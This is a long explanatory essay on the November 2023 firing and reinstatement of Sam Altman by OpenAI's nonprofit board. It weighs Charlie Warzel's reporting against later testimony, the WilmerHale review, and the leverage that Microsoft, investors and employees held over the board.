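# Charlie Warzel on the OpenAI board crisis and Sam Altman's return

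## The five days at OpenAI and what Warzel wrote about them

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the night of 21 November Altman had the job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, wrote about the crisis as it unfolded and about OpenAI again the following spring. The episode is interesting largely because a handful of directors had the legal right to run the company, but other people had enough leverage to force a decision without that right. OpenAI's odd legal form made this gap between legal authority and leverage unusually wide.

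### A business under a nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with no shareholders and a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most later arguments about the board depend on another sentence in the charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest, and the directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. Humanity cannot sue a board or vote it out, and although state attorneys general supervise nonprofits, the directors themselves decided from day to day what the duty required of them.

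OpenAI's charter includes a promise few ordinary companies would make, which is to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and that it knew of no legal structure that would let it raise that much while still serving its mission. So it set up a capped-profit subsidiary, in which investors and employees could own stakes but earn only limited returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

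The nonprofit board kept control of the whole organization. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the subsidiary's obligation to the charter came first, even at the expense of their entire stake. OpenAI put notices about its structure in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The board's safety mandate was this duty to put the mission ahead of investors' returns. It was broader than preventing accidents because the mission also covers who benefits from AGI.

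OpenAI designed these rules for a much smaller organisation. In 2019 the subsidiary had about 100 employees and planned to concentrate on new technology instead of commercial products. By November 2023 it had about 770, ChatGPT had been on the market for a year, and investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Microsoft had put in $1 billion at the start and had raised its total to more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. In return it got a claim on a capped share of future profits, but no seat on the nonprofit board. (The arrangement lasted until October 2025, when, as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out, the business became a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit holds a stake.)

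### The directors

Six people sat on the nonprofit board on the morning of 17 November. Three of them worked at OpenAI and three did not.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Part in the firing | On the board of 29 November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Lost job and seat | No |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chairman of the board | Lost the chair | No |
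| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | In favour | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | In favour | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | In favour | No |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | In favour | No |
| Bret Taylor | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce, a software company | Not yet a director | Yes, as chair |
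| Larry Summers | Economist, former US Treasury secretary | Not yet a director | Yes |

The board therefore split four to two, though the six directors never met as a group to vote. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without a formal meeting or warning. Altman learned of the decision minutes before it took effect, and Brockman learned of it after that.

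The three outside directors made up only half the board, so they needed an insider's vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever gave them one. Three other directors (the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, and the former congressman Will Hurd) had resigned earlier in 2023. Had they stayed, the board would have had nine members, and removing Altman would have required at least one of the three to vote with the other four.

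### From the firing to the new board

- **Friday 17 November.** Around noon in San Francisco the board dismissed Altman over a video call, and it announced the decision soon afterwards. In its statement, which OpenAI (2023) published, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board meant Brockman to give up the chair and stay on as an employee, but Brockman quit that afternoon, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal* reported. Three senior researchers resigned too.
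- **Saturday 18 November.** Investors pressed for Altman's return. According to press reports at the time, the directors agreed in principle to resign and then let the deadline pass.
- **Sunday 19 November.** Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The talks failed, and the board hired a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had co-founded the company that became the streaming site Twitch. Dario Amodei, head of the rival laboratory Anthropic, had declined to discuss a deal that might have merged the two companies.
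- **Monday 20 November.** Microsoft announced that Altman, Brockman and several colleagues would join it to run a new AI research team. At OpenAI, 745 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever was one of them, and apologised in public for having taken part in the firing.
- **Tuesday 21 November.** Late in the evening OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman's return under a new board, which 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* reported. On the US East Coast it was already the 22nd, the date on the report by Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, and many accounts use that later date.
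- **Wednesday 29 November.** OpenAI made the return official and named its "initial" board of three, as Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, reported.

Both interim chief executives must have disappointed the board. During her two days in charge, Murati pushed to bring Altman and Brockman back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, and he later welcomed the settlement.

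The terms were less one-sided than the speed of the reversal suggests. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation. Murati went back to being chief technology officer. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, so D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had removed Altman to stay on, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI names new initial board with Sam Altman as CEO*. Microsoft, which had almost no notice of the firing, gained an observer who could attend board meetings but not vote.

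On 29 November, Altman and Taylor set out the new leadership's plans in two messages to staff, which they made public in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer. Taylor promised a larger board, a review of the events, and a better governance structure that "all stakeholders" could trust, including users, customers, employees, partners and community members. He also repeated the mission to benefit all of humanity, so the list is not evidence of a change of purpose, although most of the people on it have some dealings with the company and most of the humanity in the charter does not. On 8 December, Taylor announced that he and Summers had chosen two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to carry out the review. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the review was over.

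### Warzel's coverage

Warzel began contributing to The Atlantic in November 2021 and later joined its staff, after working at BuzzFeed and in the Opinion section of The New York Times. He covers technology, especially online extremism and the most powerful platforms, according to Editor & Publisher's *The Atlantic announces hire of Charlie Warzel as staff writer*. During the crisis, Galaxy Brain was his newsletter for Atlantic subscribers. Since late 2025 it has also been a weekly video podcast. MediaPost covered the podcast's launch in *'The Atlantic' Starts Podcast To Make Sense Of The 'Online Firehose'*.

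His relevant work, in order:

- 18 November 2023 at the latest, before Altman's return: a post on the social network Threads.
- 19 November 2023, with an update on the 20th, before the return: "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", in The Atlantic, with Karen Hao.
- Exact day unconfirmed: an interview about the crisis in The Atlantic Daily, the magazine's daily newsletter.
- Byline and exact day unconfirmed: "The Money Always Wins", in The Atlantic.
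- 21 May 2024, after the return: "OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game", in The Atlantic.
- The same week of May 2024: an interview with NPR, the American public radio network.

In a single hedged sentence on Threads, Warzel mentioned having had "some internal convos" and suggested that the people most focused on AI catastrophe, and on the abstract principle of AGI for everyone's benefit, might also be people who "do not fully think through the more human/money elements" of what they had done. They had fired the figurehead of generative AI and angered a company that had invested $10 billion. *My precious* (2023), a fromjason.xyz blog post dated 18 November, reproduces the sentence, so Warzel wrote it within about a day of the firing, before the staff letter or Microsoft's job offer existed. That makes it better evidence of Warzel's judgement than anything written after the 21st, but Warzel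 was guessing at what the directors had overlooked and did not predict Altman's return.

"Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" is a reported article that Warzel wrote with Hao. They interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press, which spoke to Hao on 22 November for *The Saga at OpenAI*. They traced the crisis to the release of ChatGPT a year earlier, which they said widened "already present ideological rifts" inside the company. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) highlighted that passage. Hao and Warzel also obtained a 2019 staff email in which Altman called the company's factions "tribes".

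Readers at the time took the article as an explanation of the firing. Willison (2023), in *20th November 2023*, an entry on a programmer's link blog, called the reporting outstanding and thought it strongly supported the theory that the dispute came from disagreement over commercial speed versus safety research. Ten interviews may not be enough to support that theory so strongly. The insiders' accounts, particularly when backed by an email from four years earlier, are good evidence that a rift existed, but weaker evidence of why four directors acted on a particular Friday. The directors themselves had complained of Altman's lack of candour and had not mentioned a quarrel over products. Willison also noted that the piece drew on Hao's research for a book, so not every finding in it should be treated as Warzel's own.

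Only the headline of "The Money Always Wins" is confirmed. techitcom's *AI and You*, a news roundup from around the time the European Union agreed on its AI law in December 2023, credits the headline to The Atlantic without naming a writer. The article's text is also unconfirmed, and the headline is not enough to reconstruct its argument, even if that argument seems plain from the headline.

The essay and the radio interview of May 2024 came six months after Altman's return, when the outcome of the fight was known. The Atlantic's podcast *Galaxy Brain* (2025) came later still. Its episodes from late March to late April 2026 covered the legacy of Twitter, AI in the office, artificial influencers, the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones and the market for short video clips, but not the OpenAI board.

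## Did the board's safety mandate fail?

The directors gave no example of what Altman had done when they dismissed him, but "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" offered an explanation. Hao and Warzel described a company divided between a camp eager to sell products and a camp that feared existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The second camp trusted the nonprofit board to halt the commercial work if necessary. In their account, ChatGPT's success drove the camps apart until the leadership split and the board acted. If that is right, the board was using its safety mandate when it fired Altman, and the mandate failed when he returned. Later evidence, much of it sworn, supports their description of the company better than their explanation of the firing.

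### From ChatGPT's launch to the vote

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and according to Hao and Warzel, almost nobody there expected much of it. Some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people tried it within five days. OpenAI moved computing power from research to the chatbot, but its servers still crashed. The trust-and-safety staff was already small, and managers moved some of them from other kinds of abuse to the most pressing one. Communication was so poor that employees learned of a colleague's firing when the name disappeared from the messaging system Slack. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. Many members of the alignment team, which worked on making models follow instructions and avoid toxic or false answers, thought the company had launched it too quickly and that their own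 safety work was insufficient.

Hao told Tech Policy Press that both camps took these months as proof that they had been right. The commercial camp saw enormous demand, while the other saw 100 million people using a tool in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways. Altman and Brockman, who came from start-ups, wanted to keep releasing products. Sutskever increasingly believed that superintelligence was close, and had led employees at a holiday party in a chant of "feel the AGI". In Hao's account, he came to agree with the people who wanted to slow down, and in November he voted with the three outside directors.

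The argument is weakest in linking the quarrel to the vote, as Hao acknowledged on 22 November. Asked whether it was still unclear why the board had fired Altman, she replied, "we have no idea, absolutely no idea", and she could not tell whether Sutskever had started the effort or only delivered the message. Readers such as Willison were therefore more confident than Hao, who co-wrote the article, that a dispute over safety had led to the firing.

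### A dispute about safety or about supervision

Two explanations of the board's vote to remove Altman are easy to confuse. The safety-dispute explanation is that the directors thought OpenAI was releasing AI too fast, Altman disagreed, and they removed him to slow it down. The supervision explanation is that they could not trust what Altman told them, so they could not oversee the company, however fast or slowly it released AI. A candid chief executive who was just as keen on new products would have satisfied directors concerned about supervision, but not directors who wanted to slow down.

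The board's own statements favour the supervision explanation. In its statement of 17 November, the board said that Altman's lack of candour hindered it in exercising its responsibilities. Two days later it told staff that his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. It did not accuse him of a reckless release in either message.

The board's choice of successors is more ambiguous. Murati had overseen the technology behind ChatGPT, which makes her an odd choice for directors who wanted to stop selling it. Shear had publicly favoured slowing AI development. But he asked about the reasons for Altman's removal before taking the job, and wrote on 20 November that it was not over any specific disagreement about safety. He added that he would not have accepted the job without the board's support for commercialising the models. His denial is fairly credible because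 he had more reason than most to welcome a safety motive, although "specific" leaves room for a more general unease.

### What Altman allegedly kept from the directors

Toner gave her first long account in a May 2024 podcast interview, as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She rejected the theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. She said Altman had spent years withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright, and that he always had an innocuous explanation. Eventually, she said, all four directors concluded that they could not believe him.

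Her best-known example is that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, later testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Hao and Warzel's reporting gives Altman a partial defence, because if OpenAI's staff expected at most 100,000 users, it is less surprising that nobody thought to brief the directors.

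Other examples are harder to excuse. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published them in 2025 in an excerpt from a book about Altman, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises:

- In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.
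- Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board.
- Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175 million, so OpenAI's investors would not see its profits. The directors were surprised to find this out. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund.

The GPT-4 incidents could support either explanation, because the missing information was about safety checks. The startup fund fits only the supervision explanation, because it had nothing to do with how dangerous a model was.

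A quarrel over a research paper Toner had co-written made matters worse in October 2023. The paper presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's, and Toner says Altman responded by lying to other directors to get her off the board. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. Sutskever also disliked the paper. He called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and said he had supported Toner's removal at one point. Although the paper was about safety, what counted against Altman was how he had tried to remove Toner. By Toner's account, the directors were already talking seriously about firing him.

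### Sutskever's memo and the evidence under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026 and has produced the most detailed evidence about Altman's firing. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of Sutskever's sworn testimony from 1 October 2025, in which he described a 52-page memo he had written for the three outside directors. Either the directors or D'Angelo alone had asked him for it. He sent it as a disappearing email, and didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

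The memo's first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. Most of the sections the lawyers went through with Sutskever concerned management: conflicting promises about how the company would be run, retaliation against Murati for her feedback, and a failure to accept or reject Dario Amodei's demands when he still worked at OpenAI.

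One section did concern safety. It alleged that Altman had misrepresented the view of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, on whether the GPT-4 Turbo model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, the internal body that reviewed models before release. Futurism reported that Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip that review. But Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. He said he had thought he knew through "secondhand knowledge".

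This is a serious weakness in the memo as a whole. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. She also told Sutskever that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. She had heard this from another executive, and Sutskever did not check it. The memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, but he recalled no discussion of interviewing them. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati testified that Altman said opposite things to different people and created "chaos", but also that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the board for a fuller justification.

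Sutskever's testimony also complicates Hao and Warzel's account of ChatGPT's role. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote, since about the time of ChatGPT's launch and before its success could have driven anyone apart. (At the trial he testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026); in the deposition he described a year of considering it, with the memo coming later at the directors' request.) He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departure of three directors in 2023 gave him that opportunity, and it explains the timing of the vote better than any product release does.

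Toner and McCauley gave similar reasons under oath. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, and said there was "no one single cause", as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

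Most of these witnesses have something to gain or defend. Toner and McCauley cast two of the votes, Murati runs an AI company, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Sutskever has also founded an AI company, but he still holds a stake in OpenAI that has grown in value, and he believes OpenAI is probably paying his lawyers. It was not in his financial interest to damage its chief executive, so his evidence about his own motives deserves more trust than the rest, though his evidence about what Altman did is much weaker.

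### The case for a safety motive

Hao's later reporting still includes safety among the board's concerns. For her book *Empire of AI* (2025) and the Atlantic article adapted from it, she drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". The board had also found that Altman had not been forthcoming about a range of issues, including a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's rules.

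That is a safety motive, but not the one in the 2023 article. Hao's sources said Sutskever complained that Altman's behaviour was eroding any chance of sound safety decisions and slowing down research. The complaint about slow research sets him apart from people who want to slow AI down. He was worried about Altman's character, which mattered so much to him because he thought AGI was near.

The directors' brief talks with Anthropic over the weekend of the firing are poor evidence that they fired Altman over safety. Anthropic had a reputation for caution, but the talks began after the firing, when the board needed someone to run the company. Sutskever recalled a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was "very unhappy" about it, and thought Toner was the most supportive of it.

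In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the internal memos in The New Yorker, after more than a hundred interviews. The documents included notes by Sutskever and by Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's closest rival. They amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", a phrase quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The New Yorker article found no single decisive proof against Altman. Amodei had left OpenAI by early 2021, well before ChatGPT, so complaints about Altman's honesty are older than the rift that the chatbot widened.

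### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

At the trial, Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and, as The Mendocino Voice reported, disagreed with the four former colleagues who had testified that he lied to or misled them. According to Quartz (2026), he called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had offered little justification for it. His complaint about the lack of justification is fair, whatever one thinks of his honesty. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. But the jurors were deciding Musk's claims about the charity, so their verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

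The WilmerHale review came closest to an official answer. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firing followed a loss of trust between the old board and Altman and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the board's 17 November statement accurately gave its reasons. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but had not conducted a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

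The investigation found that the board did not have to fire Altman, but also that the former directors had been truthful about their reasons. Toner and McCauley replied that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). The summary does not address whether Altman had deceived anyone. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said some people inside OpenAI felt things had been "covered up or deliberately not documented". Sutskever had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but said he was too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

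### How much of the 2023 account survives

Nothing in the testimony contradicts Hao and Warzel's description of OpenAI as divided and overstretched, and they identified Sutskever as a central figure before that was clear. Their explanation of the firing as a dispute over safety is less well supported. The board's statements, Shear's denial, Toner's account, the memo and WilmerHale's summary all indicate that distrust was the immediate cause, and Sutskever seems to have wanted Altman removed since ChatGPT's release or earlier. Safety probably mattered only in that fear of AGI made the directors less willing to tolerate a chief executive they did not believe.

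Even so, the safety mandate failed. If Hagey's account is right, the directors believed in two safety approvals that did not exist, and they would have believed in them just as readily whether the three GPT-4 enhancements were harmless or dangerous. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. The directors could legally stop a release, but they depended on Altman to tell them when they might need to. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's lawyers, testified that a board cannot accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misleading colleagues about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Schizer was assuming facts that Musk's side still had to prove, but the principle does not depend on them.

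The mandate failed again after the directors acted on their distrust. According to Hagey, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, or else the executive team would quit. The directors were reluctant to explain. Sutskever recalled that when executives argued that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. The charter arguably allows for that, since it puts humanity ahead of the company. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he did not think these were extreme enough, and he later signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

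Warzel's guess on Threads about the "human/money elements" of the firing has held up better than the article's explanation. WilmerHale found that the directors did not expect to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

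## The leverage of employees, investors and Microsoft

Warzel's early post on Threads was about both people and money. By the time of "The Money Always Wins", after Altman's return, the conclusion was about money alone. (A reader who quoted part of the article online soon afterwards credited it to Warzel, so the byline is reasonably secure.)

Warzel calls the outcome "the triumph of a Bay Area operator and dealmaker over OpenAI's charter". Microsoft's investment, much of it reportedly in computing power instead of cash, gave it the means to reopen negotiations. Nadella then offered Altman and Brockman a research group of their own. In Warzel's view, Microsoft could not lose after that, because it would either keep its access to OpenAI's data and intellectual property or absorb the company. Altman could not lose either, since he would get his job back or carry on with Microsoft's full support.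 Warzel and Hao also told The Atlantic Daily that the firing could entrench a tech giant.

Court documents and testimony released since then support much of this. They also suggest that Microsoft's position was less comfortable than it looked, and that employees mattered at least as much as investors.

### What Microsoft could do without a vote

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that examined more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. Microsoft also built supercomputers for OpenAI and ran its cloud computing. In return, besides its share of the profits, it got a licence to sell OpenAI's technology and the right to station 20 of its own employees there, according to Nadella's testimony as reported in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9*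 (2026).

Money influenced OpenAI well before the crisis. Murati testified that the goal people at OpenAI cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft needed to see that figure before it would invest again.

Microsoft also had some formal power. Under the 2019 agreement, investors had to approve "Major Decisions", including a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. Their votes were weighted by how much they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. Firing the chief executive isn't among the examples GeekWire gives, so the board could dismiss Altman without their approval. But it would probably have needed Microsoft's approval for the merger with Anthropic that came up that weekend.

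What Microsoft lacked was people. It already held a perpetual licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, including source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), for everything short of AGI. Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* pointed out that the open question was whether Microsoft would have the talent to use it. The job offer answered that question, and Microsoft prepared it remarkably fast:

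- On Friday 17 November, Murati warned Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.
- On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman, "I have one idea." By 8:25 that evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file the papers when the state office opened on Monday.
- On Sunday night Nadella made the offer public.

Microsoft estimated that matching the pay and unvested equity (shares promised but not yet earned) of OpenAI's 770 employees would cost about $25 billion, or roughly $32 million each, a figure Nadella confirmed in a deposition. Stratechery, by contrast, thought one could argue that Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0". Nadella said that hiring the staff "was definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. He was testifying for a defendant and had reason to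 play down Microsoft's gains, but $25 billion is still a lot to pay for people whose work Microsoft could already use. Warzel was right that Microsoft had a good fallback, though an expensive one.

It is less clear whether Microsoft threatened to withhold computing or cash. On 19 November, Fortune's *In the battle to bring Altman back to OpenAI* (2023) traced Microsoft's "whip hand" to "cold hard cash". OpenAI's high valuation came from sales of existing shares, which raised money for the sellers, not the company. So OpenAI could be worth $86 billion on paper and still struggle to pay its bills without Microsoft. But GeekWire's account of the documents includes no threat to cut OpenAI off. Musk's lawyers chose those documents to support a case against Microsoft, among others, and would presumably have wanted to include such a threat. Perhaps nobody needed to make one, because the directors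 knew that Microsoft ran OpenAI's servers.

Nadella also told Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, and said in a podcast interview that "we are below them, above them and around them". Musk's lawyer presented this remark to Nadella as a sign of control. Nadella replied that it referred to the technology, which Microsoft would still have had if OpenAI had collapsed, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Even on Nadella's reading, the remark helps explain why Microsoft could bargain hard.

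### The staff letter and the share sale

The employees' letter of 20 November had at least 725 signatures, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023), and later reached 745. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They demanded the board's resignation, two new lead directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and the return of Altman and Brockman.

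The employees wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, and that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. That assurance made the threat much more credible. Any good AI researcher could have found another job in November 2023, but without it, 700 people would have struggled to find jobs together, under the same boss, by the end of the week.

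Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading the tender offer to buy employees' shares. The purchase was in its final stages when, on 19 November, Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that it was now in doubt. Investors could therefore put pressure on the board by not completing the deal. Josh Kushner, who founded Thrive and had known Altman for years, later said of the firing, "We just immediately went to war."

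The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If employees had sold the full $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, though other shareholders could also sell and senior staff held far more stock than junior staff. The sale was set to go ahead again as soon as Altman was reinstated.

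Some of the staff probably signed to protect their payout, but there is also evidence of loyalty. Before the staff letter, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. But the share sale was in doubt from Saturday onwards, so we cannot tell the two motives apart from the timing.

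Sutskever is the one signatory who has given his reasons under oath. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* he said he had not been concerned about losing his equity, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. At the trial he said he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. But he was a director and co-founder who had helped cause the crisis, so his motives are weak evidence of why an engineer two years into the job signed.

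Altman and Brockman may have encouraged the revolt. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Her account is second-hand, and she was on the losing side. Employees probably also felt some social pressure, since refusing to sign when nine out of ten colleagues had signed would be seen as taking a side.

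Employees never had to carry out their threat. Some later reporting suggested that they had very little wish to work for Microsoft, and they had asked for Altman's return to OpenAI. If the board had held out, 300 people might have resigned rather than 745, but that could still have crippled the company.

### Could the board have held out?

The following argument is a reconstruction, since Warzel does not set one out formally. The claim about Microsoft's capital is his, and the rest supplies what the conclusion seems to need.

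1. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, requires enormous capital and a small pool of skilled people.
2. Investors can withhold the capital, and the people can leave.
3. A nonprofit board cannot replace either of them quickly.
4. Therefore the board cannot enforce a decision that both oppose, whatever its legal rights.

The need for capital is hard to dispute. Casey Newton wrote in *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published in his technology newsletter Platformer, that OpenAI's founders had set out to raise $1 billion and then discovered that even this "doesn't get you very far". Sutskever told the court, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." But Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said at the trial that computing power, while necessary for commercial products, was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

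If Campbell is right, Warzel's conclusion is too strong. The directors could have enforced their decision if they had accepted a much smaller OpenAI, or none at all, which Toner had told the executives would be consistent with the mission. But they could not also have kept a leading AI company. This claim is narrower than Warzel's and has much better evidence. It also means that the outcome depended partly on whether the directors were willing to lose the company, and Sutskever, at least, was not.

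Employees could plainly leave OpenAI. It was harder for Microsoft to leave, because it had $13 billion at stake and needed OpenAI's researchers to keep improving the models in its products. But its licence and the job offer made it better placed than the board to survive a break-up.

The claim that the board could not replace employees, investors or Microsoft is convincing over the five days of the crisis but looks weaker over five years. During the crisis, Anthropic's chief executive turned the directors down, and OpenAI depended on a single computing supplier. In November 2025, however, OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud business, so other suppliers were available to a company that had time to negotiate and still had its staff.

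OpenAI's history also suggests that a funder's leverage depends more on how hard the funder is to replace than on how much money it provides. Musk was the nonprofit's main early funder and put in $38 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. When the founders discussed a for-profit structure in 2017, he insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests. They could not agree, Musk left the board in early 2018, and OpenAI found a richer backer the following year. Microsoft in 2023 was far harder to replace than Musk had been.

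The argument also assumes that the staff would have sided with Altman whatever the board did. The directors gave them very little reason not to. Nadella testified that board members would not give clear answers about their decision. He speculated about "jealousies" and called the affair "amateur city". Employees did not need a financial motive to choose a popular chief executive over four directors who would not explain themselves.

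In 2025, after new details of the board's reasons had come out, Newton asked again in Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* whether an explanation would have changed the result. Murati's behaviour suggests that it might not have, since she knew the allegations as well as anyone and still worked to bring Altman back. But junior staff who had never seen Sutskever's memo might have reacted differently to it. A good explanation could plausibly have cut the number of signatures by a third or more, but OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft for computing power.

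### What Altman and Microsoft had to accept

Microsoft had some influence over the choice of the new board, but it was limited. On 21 November Altman texted Nadella and Scott to ask about possible directors. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott gave another a "Strong strong no". The court redacted the names of the people they discussed, none of whom joined the board. GeekWire calls this "something closer to a shadow veto", which seems fair because Microsoft had no board seat.

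Altman and his supporters could not simply dictate the terms of his return. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, objected to the deal that Altman eventually accepted. Smith considered Larry Summers "so mercurial" and thought it "too risky" to let him decide Altman's future. Altman replied, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Summers joined the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed on it, although the staff had demanded that every director resign. Altman's side also accepted an investigation and the loss of his board seat.

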